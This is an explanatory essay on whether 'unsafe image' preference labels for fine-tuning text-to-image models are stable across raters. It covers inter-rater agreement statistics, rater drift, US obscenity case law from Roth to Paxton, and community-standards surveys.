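# Is "unsafe image" a stable target for preference labels?

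## What would it mean for "unsafe image" to be a stable label?

A text-to-image model generates pictures from written prompts. Many of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. Text-to-image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, and they can produce nudity, gore and hateful scenes, which researchers call unsafe imagery. One way to reduce such output is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples chosen to change its behaviour. Those examples often carry preference labels, each of which records one person's judgement that one output is better than another, or acceptable where another is not. Anyone who fine-tunes on a few people's labels assumes that other people would have given nearly the same ones. "Unsafe" is a stable target if different raters would apply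 it to nearly the same images across communities, settings and years.

### One person to label, one to check

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) openly made that bet in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. Their method, D3PO, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to diffusion models. DPO adjusts a model using preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate model to score them.

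For the safety experiment, Yang and colleagues wrote 14 prompts that hint at sex without quite asking for it, among them "provocative art", "ambiguous beauty", "sexy pose" and "whispers of desire". The model produced 1,000 images in each of ten rounds, seven at a time from the same prompt and the same starting noise. One person tagged the unsafe images, and a second person double-checked. Each round's tags were used to adjust the model, and the next round began from the adjusted version. Yang and colleagues reported that after the tenth round the model consistently produced safe images.

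They said two people were enough because of the "relatively minor variations in human judgments about image safety". They cited no study for this and gave neither a written definition of "unsafe" nor a score for how well the two people agreed. The sentence also appears in the conference version, *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2024).

For a different task, judging how well an image matched its prompt, the same researchers used 16 evaluators, who compared two images for each of 4,000 prompts in every round. That works out to 500 images per person, the same as in the safety task, where two people split 1,000 images. Workload therefore explains the larger number of evaluators about as well as greater disagreement would, so the headcounts are little evidence that people disagree more about matching than about safety. The researchers' stated reason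 is a factual claim about human judgement, so it can be checked against evidence.

The experiment is now three years old, and researchers have since found other ways to get labels, some of which don't involve more people. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) steers a model away from unsafe pictures by adding words to the prompt, and needs only 25 safe and 25 unsafe reference images for each system. At least three raters had to agree on each label, and the team threw out ambiguous images. This gives clean examples, but it also removes the images that would test whether the label is stable. *GuardPaint* (2026) takes its training labels directly from an automated auditor and needs no extra human annotation, though somebody still had to decide what counts as a violation.

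### Five ways the label can shift

The most familiar problem is disagreement between raters. Two people with the same instructions may label the same picture differently because one missed something in the background, or because one is harder to shock. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes distinguishing these cases by asking the same people again later. If they disagree with each other but each repeats their earlier labels, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict their own earlier labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult.

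Communities can disagree with each other about which images are unsafe even when the members of each community agree among themselves. Five graduate students from one laboratory might agree almost perfectly and still produce labels that a congregation in another country would reject. The students' data would not reveal this disagreement, because nobody who might have objected labeled the images.

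Whether an image is unsafe also depends on where it appears. A picture of a bare breast may belong in a cancer-screening leaflet, a life-drawing course or a pornographic site. A photograph of bodies after an airstrike may be acceptable on a newspaper's front page but too gory for a children's app. Raters see a generated image without any setting, so they have to imagine one, and training on their labels then affects the model's output in every setting where it is used.

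Labels can also shift over time, both as norms change over decades and as a rater's standard changes within a single sitting. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked students whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some students, and those students began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning people nor paying them to stay consistent stopped this. The same thing happened when people sorted 800 faces into threatening and harmless, and when they judged whether 240 research proposals were ethical.

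The D3PO experiment recreates these conditions by design, because unsafe images become rarer each round if the training works. The rater's idea of "unsafe" may then widen to include milder images, which the next round would train away as well. Nobody measured whether this happened. A later paper, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), describes studies in which the direction of the drift depended on feedback. People who learn after each item whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report rare items and miss more of them. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories tend to widen the rare category, though people who search a cluttered scene for a target mostly do not. Tagging images one after another looks more like sorting, and "unsafe" has no answer key, so widening seems the likelier risk. This would be less clear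 if a second person kept overruling the rater, since corrections are a kind of feedback.

Finally, written definitions differ. A rulebook that bans nudity and one that bans sexual activity will classify a painted Venus differently, even if the same person applies both consistently. In the D3PO experiment, the tag was just the word "unsafe". All 14 prompts concerned sex, so in practice the tag probably meant something close to explicit content (nudity or sexual activity), which is much narrower than unsafe imagery. Even if people vary little in how they judge explicit content, they might still vary a lot in how they judge violence or hate.

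### How to score agreement

Researchers usually test a label by having several people apply it to the same items and measuring how much they agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns that raw agreement can overstate reliability, especially when one category is much more common than the other. Two people who almost always answer "safe" will agree on most images even if they are looking at different features.

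Cohen's kappa, a score for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their usual rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. If both raters mark the same share p of the images unsafe, we expect them by chance to both label p² of the images unsafe and (1 − p)² safe, so Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

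Suppose two raters label 1,000 images and agree on 950. The table shows two such cases, one in which each rater marks half the images unsafe and one in which each marks 5% unsafe.

| | Each marks half unsafe | Each marks 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 475 | 25 |
| Only one says unsafe | 50 | 50 |
| Both say safe | 475 | 925 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
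| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 |

In the first pile, kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.90. In the second it is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. The lower figure reflects real disagreement about which images are unsafe. In the second pile, at least one rater tagged 75 images unsafe, but the raters agreed on only 25 of those, a third. In the first pile they agreed on 475 out of 525. In the extreme case, a rater who never tags anything will agree on 95% of images with a colleague who tags 5%, but their kappa is zero.

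Real data can be even more lopsided. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a comparison of AI systems from different providers, found raw agreement of 95.1%. But one category was so dominant that chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, so kappa was 0.29.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each person sees only some of the images. For a yes-or-no label with no missing ratings, alpha is close to kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that alpha differs from the version of kappa that pools the raters' rates only by a small correction for sample size. In the 5% example, the two scores differ by less than 0.001.

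Statisticians still argue over whether kappa treats rare categories fairly, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out both sides. Kilem Gwet objects that the formula estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as though every rating were a guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects are nearly all alike. Gwet's own score, AC1, puts chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), and on the 5% pile it gives 0.94 where kappa gives 0.47. But AC1 also gives about 0.90 to two people who each tag a random 5% of the images without looking at them, while kappa gives them 0. Menzner and Leidner conclude that the scores measure different things, and that nobody should choose between them after seeing which is the most flattering. They recommend publishing the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside whichever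 coefficient a study uses.

In image safety, researchers largely choose the base rate of unsafe images. Prompts written to provoke, like those in the D3PO experiment, can produce many borderline and unsafe images, while a sample of ordinary requests may contain few. The same two raters, judging equally well, can get quite different kappas on the two sets. Verbal grades for kappa don't account for this. A common scale calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" whatever the mix of images, and James notes that its thresholds are not universally accepted.

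All of these scores also assume that the raters worked independently. Someone who checks another person's tags sees those tags first and is likely to leave a doubtful one unchanged. If Yang and colleagues had published their checker's agreement rate, it would probably have overstated how stable the label is.

### Random error and systematic difference

Suppose that each rater gives an image a score for how unsafe it is, and that the score has three parts: the standard that the wider public would apply (s), a lean that this group of raters shares (b), and a slip peculiar to one rater on one image (e). The average over n raters is then

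average score = s + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

If the slips are independent and as likely to go one way as the other, the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The shared lean stays as large as it was, however many raters from the same group join in. Tired eyes and misplaced clicks belong with the slips. A difference between communities, settings or written definitions belongs with the lean, and so does a drift that carries every rater the same way. (The public may have no single standard at all, in which case s is itself a fiction, and averaging only hides the fact.)

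Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of someone trying to measure height with bathroom scales. Stepping on the scales repeatedly will make the readings more reliable, but they will still measure weight.

The distinction between random and systematic errors matters when a model is trained on the labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this using simulated data with known true labels. They corrupted the labels to 200 different degrees, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items, and scored it on another 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the errors were random, the network largely did not learn them, and it scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network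 learned to overuse it too. At lower kappas, its score against the corrupted labels therefore overstated its performance. The kappa at which this began depended on how strongly the true labels were related to the data. It was around 0.55 when the relationship was very strong, but could be above 0.8 when it was weak, and many computational linguists took 0.8 as a guarantee of sound data.

They advised paying less attention to the size of the disagreement and more to its pattern. With a two-way label such as safe or unsafe, a simple first check is whether one person did most of the extra tagging on the images that split the raters, and on what kind of picture. In the example above, the disagreement would look like noise if the 50 split images fell evenly between the two raters, but not if one rater alone kept tagging swimwear.

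The simulation used invented data and a simple classifier, so its thresholds do not carry over to image models, but its mechanism probably does. Yang and colleagues tracked their model's progress through human annotations of its output and describe no outside judge of safety. If their rater had tagged every bare shoulder as unsafe, the model would have learned to cover shoulders, and the measured safety rate would still have risen.

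## How do American courts decide that an image is obscene?

Long before anyone trained an image model, American courts had to turn "obscene", a vague word for objectionable pictures, into a usable label. Obscenity is sexual material that a government may ban outright because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not cover it. Most pornography is not legally obscene, and neither are gore and hateful imagery, so the cases bear on only one part of "unsafe". For that part, they provide a written definition and higher courts that sometimes looked at the same pictures again and overruled the jury, both of which the D3PO experiment lacked.

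### From the most corruptible reader to the average one

The earliest test, which some American courts adopted, came from England. In *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), the judges asked whether material tended to "deprave and corrupt" people who were open to immoral influences. According to Teaching American History's edition of *Miller v. California*, courts using this test could condemn a whole work for one isolated passage, and they judged it by its effect on the most susceptible reader. The test is fairly clear, but it limits adults to material fit for the most impressionable person who might come across it.

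Justice William Brennan rejected Hicklin for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roth v. United States* (1957). Jurors now had to ask whether an average person, applying the community's current standards, would find that the main theme of the whole work appealed to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning roughly a lustful or shameful one. The defence objected that the meaning of words like "obscene" varies with the person, time and place. Brennan conceded that the words were imprecise, but replied that the Constitution does not demand impossible precision and that a few marginal cases do not make a law too vague to enforce.

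In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, for showing the French film *The Lovers*. Ohio objected almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel. The film had already played in about 100 American cities, two of them in Ohio. The justices voted six to three to reverse the conviction, but they wrote six opinions, none supported by more than two justices.

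Justice Potter Stewart wrote one of the six opinions. He thought the Constitution let states punish only "hard-core pornography", which he declined to define. "I know it when I see it," he wrote, "and the motion picture involved in this case is not that." Stewart was quite sure of his own judgement and used it to acquit, though people usually quote the first half of the sentence as a joke about vagueness. He gave no reason to expect that other people would draw the line where he did. The person who tagged "unsafe" images for Yang and colleagues was in much the same position.

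The justices also disagreed about whose standards counted. The idea of a community standard goes back to Judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1913 that "obscene" should mark the point society had reached in its compromise "between candor and shame". Brennan read this as a standard that changes over time but not from town to town, and he wanted a single national one. Chief Justice Earl Warren answered that nobody could prove what the national standard was, and that perhaps there shouldn't be one.

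Thirteen Supreme Court obscenity decisions between 1957 and 1968 produced 55 separate opinions, according to a count repeated in *The Myth Revisited* (2026) by Jennifer Kinsley, an Ohio appeals judge and law professor. Justices can vote the same way for different reasons, so the count overstates how often they disagreed about the material itself. Still, nine trained judges working from the same precedents could not agree for over a decade on how to define obscenity.

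### The Miller test

A majority finally settled on one test in *Miller v. California* (1973). The defendant had mailed advertisements for illustrated sex books. An envelope with five of his brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened it and complained to the police. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five of the nine justices, set out three things that a jury must still find before it can call a work obscene.

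| Part of the test | What the jury must find | Whose view counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest | The whole work appeals to a prurient interest in sex | The average person, applying contemporary community standards |
| Patent offensiveness | The work shows sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way | The same average person, within limits that appeal courts enforce |
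| Serious value | The whole work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | A reasonable person, wherever the trial takes place |

The last entry in the table comes from *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court's most recent change to the test. Two attendants at adult bookshops in Rockford had sold magazines to detectives, and the trial judges told the juries to apply Illinois standards to every part of the test, including the magazines' value. Justice Byron White held that juries should not judge value by state standards, because a work's value does not depend on how many local people accept it, and a work may pass even if only a minority sees value in it. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted this as a reading of *Miller*, but he thought it "quite impossible" to assess artistic value objectively, because accomplished people had found art in a copy of a soup can.

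The Court let two parts of the obscenity label, offensiveness and prurient appeal, vary from place to place, and tried to hold the third, value, constant. Burger put some limits on the variation by confining obscenity to "hard core" sexual conduct and giving examples of what a state could list, such as depictions of real or simulated sexual intercourse and lewd displays of the genitals. States write that list, but the Court held in *Smith v. United States* (1977) that a legislature can no more declare what community standards are than it can define "reasonableness".

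Jurors also differ from most image raters in that they have to estimate what the average person in the community would think, rather than give their own view. The Supreme Court has said more than once that this is meant to keep jurors' personal opinions out of the verdict. In terms of the earlier formula, a juror should try to report s, the public's standard, and leave out b, the lean of people like themselves. This works only if jurors know what their neighbours think, which researchers have tested with surveys.

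### How big is a community?

The Supreme Court has never set geographic boundaries for the community whose standards jurors apply. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), a federal case about an advertisement mailed to some 55,000 people around the country, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that jurors may draw on what they know of "the community or vicinage" they come from. For a trial in San Diego, that meant the Southern District of California. A distributor who mails the same brochure to several federal districts may therefore face several standards, which Rehnquist considered constitutional. The trial judge in *Hamling* had told the jury to use national standards, but the Court upheld the convictions because it did not believe that a narrower instruction would have changed the result.

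On the same day, in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Court allowed judges to tell jurors to apply "community standards" without specifying a community. According to the Free Speech Center, courts have accepted communities as large as California or Texas and as small as a three-county metropolitan area.

The *Hamling* jury also shows how a picture's surroundings can change the label. The advertisement was a collage of photographs from an illustrated edition of a government report on pornography. The jurors convicted the defendants for mailing the collage but could not reach a verdict on the book the photographs came from. The two outcomes may have been consistent, since the test applies to each work as a whole and the book had a long text around its pictures. The defendants argued that the outcomes were inconsistent, and Rehnquist replied that inconsistency would not matter, because juries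 may reach different results even on identical material.

Juries have apparently disagreed about the same film. The Free Speech Center quotes two First Amendment advocates, Lawrence Walters and Clyde DeWitt, who wrote in 2005 that one jury had found a film obscene and another had not, in the same courthouse, before the same judge, within weeks. Both juries came from one community, so a difference between communities can't explain the split. Courts don't put the same film before a series of juries, and prosecutors choose which films go to trial, so there is no proper sample of repeated verdicts from which to calculate a kappa.

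Appeal courts can reverse a jury that wrongly finds something obscene. In *Jenkins*, jurors in Albany, Georgia, had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film that had appeared on many lists of the best films of 1971. The Supreme Court's justices watched the film and reversed the conviction. Rehnquist noted that the camera stayed off the actors' bodies during the sex scenes and that nudity alone does not make a film obscene. He added that a conviction over a picture of a woman with a bare midriff would fall outside the legal definition and could not stand, even if a properly instructed jury agreed on it unanimously. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so appeals narrow the range of things labeled obscene but do not make acquittals more consistent.

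The test also depends on the date. In 2018 Gerald Belfer asked a federal court in Ohio to erase his 1962 conviction for mailing an obscene advertisement, arguing that it would not offend contemporary standards. As Kinsley recounts, the judge refused because "contemporary" meant at the time of the charge. The same advertisement could therefore be correctly labeled obscene for 1962 and not obscene for 2018.

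### The same web page in every county

The Court in *Miller* assumed that sellers could decide where to send their material. Brennan had already objected in *Jacobellis* that a conviction in one town would scare off sellers everywhere else, and the web made this worse, because a page posted in Los Angeles is available in rural Pennsylvania whether or not its publisher wants readers there. Prosecutors took advantage of this in *United States v. Extreme Associates*, where federal agents in Pittsburgh bought films online from a Los Angeles company so that the case could go before a jury in western Pennsylvania.

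The Supreme Court confronted the problem in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002). A 1998 statute, the Child Online Protection Act, made it a crime for commercial websites to expose minors to harmful sexual material, and it defined that material partly by community standards. A federal appeals court had blocked the Act because every website would have to satisfy "the most restrictive community's standards". Eight justices sent the case back for further work. They agreed that community standards did not by themselves make the Act unconstitutional, but on the question of which community counts online they went several ways:

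- Justice Clarence Thomas, with two colleagues, saw no reason to treat the internet differently from the post. People who publish into a community have to live with its standards.
- Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought a national standard was needed for obscenity online, and that jurors could apply one.
- Justice Stephen Breyer read the Act as already containing a national standard. Otherwise, he wrote, the most puritan communities would have "a heckler's Internet veto" over everyone else.
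- Justice Anthony Kennedy, also with two colleagues, agreed that varying standards were a real burden on web publishers, but wanted the lower court to work out first how much material the Act covered.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented and would have kept the Act blocked for the reason the appeals court gave. It never took effect.

Lower courts then disagreed about how to read those opinions. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case of two men who sent pornographic spam. It concluded that juries must use a national standard for obscenity on the internet, but it upheld the convictions because the law had been unclear at the time of the trial. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, declined to follow *Kilbride* in *United States v. Little* (2010). It treated the justices' remarks about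 a national standard as non-binding and approved the use of local standards in the trial of a pornography producer in Tampa. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

The split may matter less in practice than on paper. A Tampa jury told to apply a national standard is still made up of local people, who have to guess what the rest of the country thinks. In *Hamling*, Rehnquist called the distinction between national and other standards "often gossamer". The technical part of the argument has also weakened since 2002. Pornhub now blocks visitors from some states instead of complying with their age-check laws, so a large publisher can at least keep out of a state, if not a county.

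### Labels that do not depend on taste

American courts do not apply community standards to sexual images of children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a jury had acquitted a Manhattan bookseller of promoting obscenity but convicted him, over the same two films, under a statute against the sexual exploitation of children. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors in such cases need not prove prurient appeal or patent offensiveness, or consider the work as a whole, because the harm lies in what someone did to a child to make the picture. Jurors must still use judgement in borderline cases, such as when they decide whether a picture of an unclothed child is "lascivious" or an ordinary family photograph, but juries in Las Vegas and Mississippi are at least trying to establish the same fact.

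That reasoning works less well for generated pictures. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend the *Ferber* rule to images made without any real child, though pictures altered to show an identifiable child are a separate matter. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers wholly invented images mainly as obscenity, so community standards apply again. The most stable label in this area of law is therefore least stable when applied to the output of a text-to-image model.

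Other material is obscene only for minors. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island shopkeeper who had sold a 16-year-old boy two magazines that an adult could lawfully have bought. New York had adapted the obscenity test of the day to minors by asking what appeals to their prurient interest, what adults in the community think unsuitable for them, and what has value for them. Warren had similarly written in *Jacobellis* that a legal treatise on pornography might be harmless in most settings but obscene if displayed to children.

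*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) applied this second label online. Texas requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors, which it defines with a version of the *Miller* test adjusted for minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Thomas wrote that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that the age check burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that the law directly burdened speech that adults have a right to see, so Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Neither side proposed a single label for all viewers, so a developer who trains a model on one set of tags has to choose which audience the tags are for.

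### What prosecutors actually charge

Kinsley mainly wanted to find out who still gets charged with obscenity. She used Bureau of Justice Statistics figures for 2015 to 2023, which show about 84 federal charges under the four main obscenity statutes, or roughly nine a year. Between 1996 and 2006 there were 309 federal indictments, about 28 a year. Under George W. Bush, federal prosecutors went after commercial producers of adult pornography. Kinsley reports that such cases have "entirely vanished" since 2015, and that obscenity charges now mostly duplicate child pornography charges. She is probably right, though her wording is a little stronger than the detail she gives. For the largest group, 54 charges of engaging in the business of selling obscenity, she says only that prosecutors often bring them in child pornography cases.

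No public body counts state prosecutions, so Kinsley searched legal databases and the legal press and asked defence lawyers. She excluded obscenity cases about material that depicted minors or was distributed to them. She found 16 cases from 2015 to 2025, compared with 25 in her earlier study, which covered 2000 to 2015, and describes this as a slight decline. The newer period is about five years shorter, so the yearly rate has hardly changed unless one also excludes two cases that were really about probation.

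In seven of the 16 cases, the defendant had shared sexual images of someone, typically an ex-girlfriend, without that person's consent, usually on Facebook. In several others, the defendant had shown images to someone who didn't want to see them. One man emailed pictures of himself to three co-workers, and another held up his phone to a barista who had turned him down. None of the 16 defendants sold pornography commercially.

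Kinsley concludes that obscenity law has moved from guarding a community's morals to protecting individual victims. If so, prosecutors still use the label "obscene", but for a different question, such as whether the woman in a photograph agreed to its circulation. People in Maine and Mississippi would probably agree on the answer because it is a matter of fact, but a rater cannot tell from the photograph.

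The *Miller* test fits these cases badly, and the results were uneven. A North Carolina court convicted a man who sent a mutual friend 24 explicit photographs of himself and his former girlfriend. A court in the Virgin Islands dismissed the charge against a man accused of secretly filming a partner masturbating and distributing the video, holding that the video was not obscene as a matter of law. A Pennsylvania court threw out one obscenity count because the photographs had been deleted and nobody could assess them, while a Massachusetts court upheld the conviction of the man who accosted the barista even though his video was never in evidence. These cases suggest that a three-part written test has not made outcomes predictable, although they are not repeated measurements of the same thing because the statutes and facts differ.

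Kinsley also suggests two reasons why prosecutors may have stopped charging adult pornography. Communities may no longer find it patently offensive, or prosecutors may see little point in convicting someone over a handful of videos when the internet supplies millions. The lack of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence that Americans have come to agree.

### Local standards or one definition

Burger defended local variation in *Miller*. He wrote that the country was "too big and too diverse" for a single standard, and that it was unrealistic to make the people of Maine or Mississippi put up with public displays that Las Vegas or New York tolerated. This argument from federalism, the division of power between the states and the national government, protects permissive places as well as strict ones. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that "What shocks me may be sustenance for my neighbor,"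 and took this diversity of taste as a reason to have no crime of obscenity at all.

Judges who wanted to protect speech used to be the main advocates of one national standard. Brennan worried that the strictest town would end up deciding what everyone could see. More recently, Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wants more prosecutions, has made the case for one. He has proposed a national definition since at least 2022, when his office's *Sen. Lee Introduces the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022) argued that the *Miller* test runs into serious trouble on the internet. Lee's office asks which community's standards, and which state's law, should apply to material available everywhere, which is a fair question after *Kilbride* and *Little*.

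The *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act*, which Senator Mike Lee reintroduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, leaves community standards and patent offensiveness out of the definition of obscenity. A picture would be obscene if it appealed to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion, showed sexual acts or lewd displays of genitals with the "objective intent" to arouse, and lacked serious value. Most commercial pornography is meant to arouse, so the definition could cover much that is now legal. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Sen. Mike Lee's obscenity bill could set the stage for a nationwide* (2025) reported that the bill would make prosecutions easier and that free speech advocates were concerned. Courts would also have to reconcile the bill with *Miller*, where the Supreme Court treated patent offensiveness as a constitutional requirement, which Congress cannot simply repeal.

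A single definition would not guarantee consistent labels either. Jurors would still decide what appeals to a prurient interest and what has serious value, and without community standards they would have less guidance about whose reaction to imagine. The bill would remove an official reason for verdicts to differ between Utah and New York, but the two juries in Walters and DeWitt's example already shared a community and a definition.

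The proposal has made little progress. As of June 2026, LegiList's *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025) listed no action on the Senate bill since its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Lee introduced it. An identical bill is before the House. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. In July 2026 Lee introduced a different kind of bill. According to his office's *Lee Introduces PROTECT Act to Prevent Online Child Exploitation* (2026), it would require platforms with explicit material to take reasonable steps to verify the age and consent of everyone who uploads it or appears in it.

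## Do people in one community share a standard?

Under the *Miller* test, jurors judge what the average person in their community would find offensive, and courts mostly assume that jurors know. Prosecutors need not offer evidence of local opinion. In *Smith v. United States*, the Supreme Court let a trial judge stop the defence from asking prospective jurors what they knew about community standards.

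Jurors can apply a community's standard only if most people in the community draw the line in about the same place, or if jurors can work out where a divided community would draw it. They must then apply that line even if they would have drawn a different one. Several surveys have tested these assumptions, often because defence lawyers wanted figures to show a jury.

### The films from a Memphis trial

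The most direct test came from a 1990 federal prosecution over three pornographic videos, *United States v. Ellwest Stereo Theaters of Memphis*. Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1995), in *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, recruited 123 residents of the five Tennessee counties that would supply the jurors. They randomly assigned 75 people to watch one of the charged films, 25 to watch an hour of clips from violent "slasher" films, and 23 to watch an ordinary film with no explicit scenes. Each person watched alone and answered the same questions before and after. The table also includes answers from a telephone survey of 478 residents, who saw no film.

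| Share answering yes | Telephone survey | Before viewing | After viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charged sexual films** | | | |
| Acceptable to me for adults to obtain and view | 57% | 81% | 77% |
| Depictions acceptable to me | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Tolerated in my community for adults to obtain and view | 62% | 79% | 73% |
| Depictions tolerated in my community | 56% | 77% | 71% |
| **Violent films** | | | |
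| Acceptable to me for adults to obtain and view | 53% | 79% | 58% |
| Depictions acceptable to me | – | 75% | 50% |
| Tolerated in my community for adults to obtain and view | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Depictions tolerated in my community | – | 83% | 83% |

About three-quarters of those who watched the charged films accepted them, and watching them barely changed their minds. Far fewer accepted the violent clips, which came from films that any video shop could rent out. Judging by the figures, six people who had accepted the violence as described rejected it after watching, and nobody went from rejecting it to accepting it.

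In *United States v. Pryba* (1988), a federal court refused to admit a telephone survey about obscenity because a verbal description did not convey the impact of the images. The Tennessee results suggest that this objection holds for violence but is largely wrong for sex. At least 85% of the people who saw the sexual films said they were what the description had led them to expect.

Linz and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that a majority accepted the violent films, and added that the films appeared to exceed community standards. The second claim goes too far because only about 24 people answered these questions. They allowed a margin of error of 10 percentage points, but the usual margin for a sample that small is nearer 20. The true share who accepted adults having access to the films could have been from under 40% to nearly 80%.

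The researchers also asked people who had seen the sexual films to imagine changes to them and rate the result on an eight-point scale from acceptable to not acceptable. The average rating for adults' access was 3.6 for the films as shown, about 5.4 if they had included rape and bondage, and 7.0 if they had included actors under 18. Linz and colleagues describe this last result as virtually no acceptance. They report averages rather than how many people accepted such material, but few could have if the average was that close to the end of the scale. Nobody was shown such scenes, partly because the prosecutor had not promised that the researchers would not be arrested for showing them.

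Surveys like this may be unable to measure one part of the *Miller* test. Only 19% of viewers said the charged films appealed to any "unhealthy, shameful, or morbid" interest in sex they might have. Their answers hardly changed when they imagined that the films involved rape or child actors, and the researchers suspected that people would not admit to such an interest.

### A majority is not a shared standard

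Even if 77% of a community accept a film, two residents picked at random will disagree about 35% of the time, and a single rater would contradict the majority in nearly one case in four.

The real majority in Tennessee was probably smaller. The researchers interviewed 496 people by telephone to find their 123 viewers, and about half of the 496 declined to watch any film. The viewers were less religious than the people in the separate telephone survey and, before they had seen anything, much more accepting. When Linz and colleagues modelled how the people who refused might have answered, a majority still accepted the sexual films under mild and moderate assumptions, but not necessarily under extreme ones. In the telephone survey, only 52% accepted the depictions, which is within sampling error of an even split. The defendant also paid for the study through its lawyers, one of whom is a co-author,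 though the published tables make it easy to see where the results are weak.

Telephone surveys in Hawaii, which defence lawyers also commissioned, found a similar mix of views. In October 1985, 68% of 405 respondents, but only 47% of those aged 55 or over, thought films showing sexual acts should be available to adults who wanted them. Only 34% of respondents would have allowed live sex shows, and no more than 6% thought minors should have access to sexually explicit material of any kind. People in both states came close to unanimity only when the question involved children, either as viewers or as performers. The answers are more than 35 years old, from when people rented such films on cassette, so they are poor evidence of where either community would draw the line now.

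### Six kinds of picture, three framings

People who disagree about pornography in general might still agree about particular kinds of picture. Fix (2016), in *A Universal Standard for Obscenity?*, looked for such agreement among politics students at Georgia State University in Atlanta. About 399 of them answered his questions online for extra credit. They rated six kinds of photograph or video, which he described in words, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). Everyone first rated how appropriate each would be for them personally to view. Fix then split the students at random, and one group rated the same list for adults in the general population while the other rated it for "a relevant educational context". These were the average ratings:

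| Depiction | For me | For adults generally | For education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude woman | 3.48 | 3.71 | 3.91 |
| Nude man | 2.98 | 3.56 | 3.69 |
| Woman performing oral sex on a man | 3.26 | 3.59 | 3.20 |
| Two men having sex | 2.36 | 3.41 | 2.66 |
| Two women having sex | 3.20 | 3.62 | 3.13 |
| Sadomasochism, bondage or violent sex | 2.57 | 3.40 | 2.77 |

Fix defined consensus as at least 75% of students giving the same verdict, and also tried a looser cut-off of 65%. At least 75% of students called two items inappropriate for their own viewing: two men having sex, and sadomasochistic or violent sex. In the educational framing, these two items met only the 65% cut-off. When students judged what was appropriate for adults generally, neither verdict reached 55% on any item. With a 55–45 split, two students picked at random would agree about half the time, roughly as often as if they had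 answered at random.

The students' average ratings for adults generally range only from 3.40 to 3.71, although the items range from a single nude to violent sex. Their personal ratings of the same items varied more than three times as much. Perhaps many students answered the general question according to whether adults should be free to watch what they like. If so, they disagreed less about the pictures than about whether anyone should restrict them. The tag "unsafe" has the same ambiguity, since one rater may use it for images that are unpleasant and another for images that nobody should be able to make.

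The framing also affected some pictures more than others. Students were more accepting of nudity in education than for their own viewing, but they rated all four sexual items as less appropriate for education than for adults generally. So a developer could not convert labels for one setting into labels for another just by making them all a little stricter or looser.

More religious students gave lower ratings overall, with a correlation of about −0.4. Men were more accepting than women of most items on the list, but less accepting of the nude man and of two men having sex. A panel of men and a panel of women could therefore differ both in how many images they reject and in which ones.

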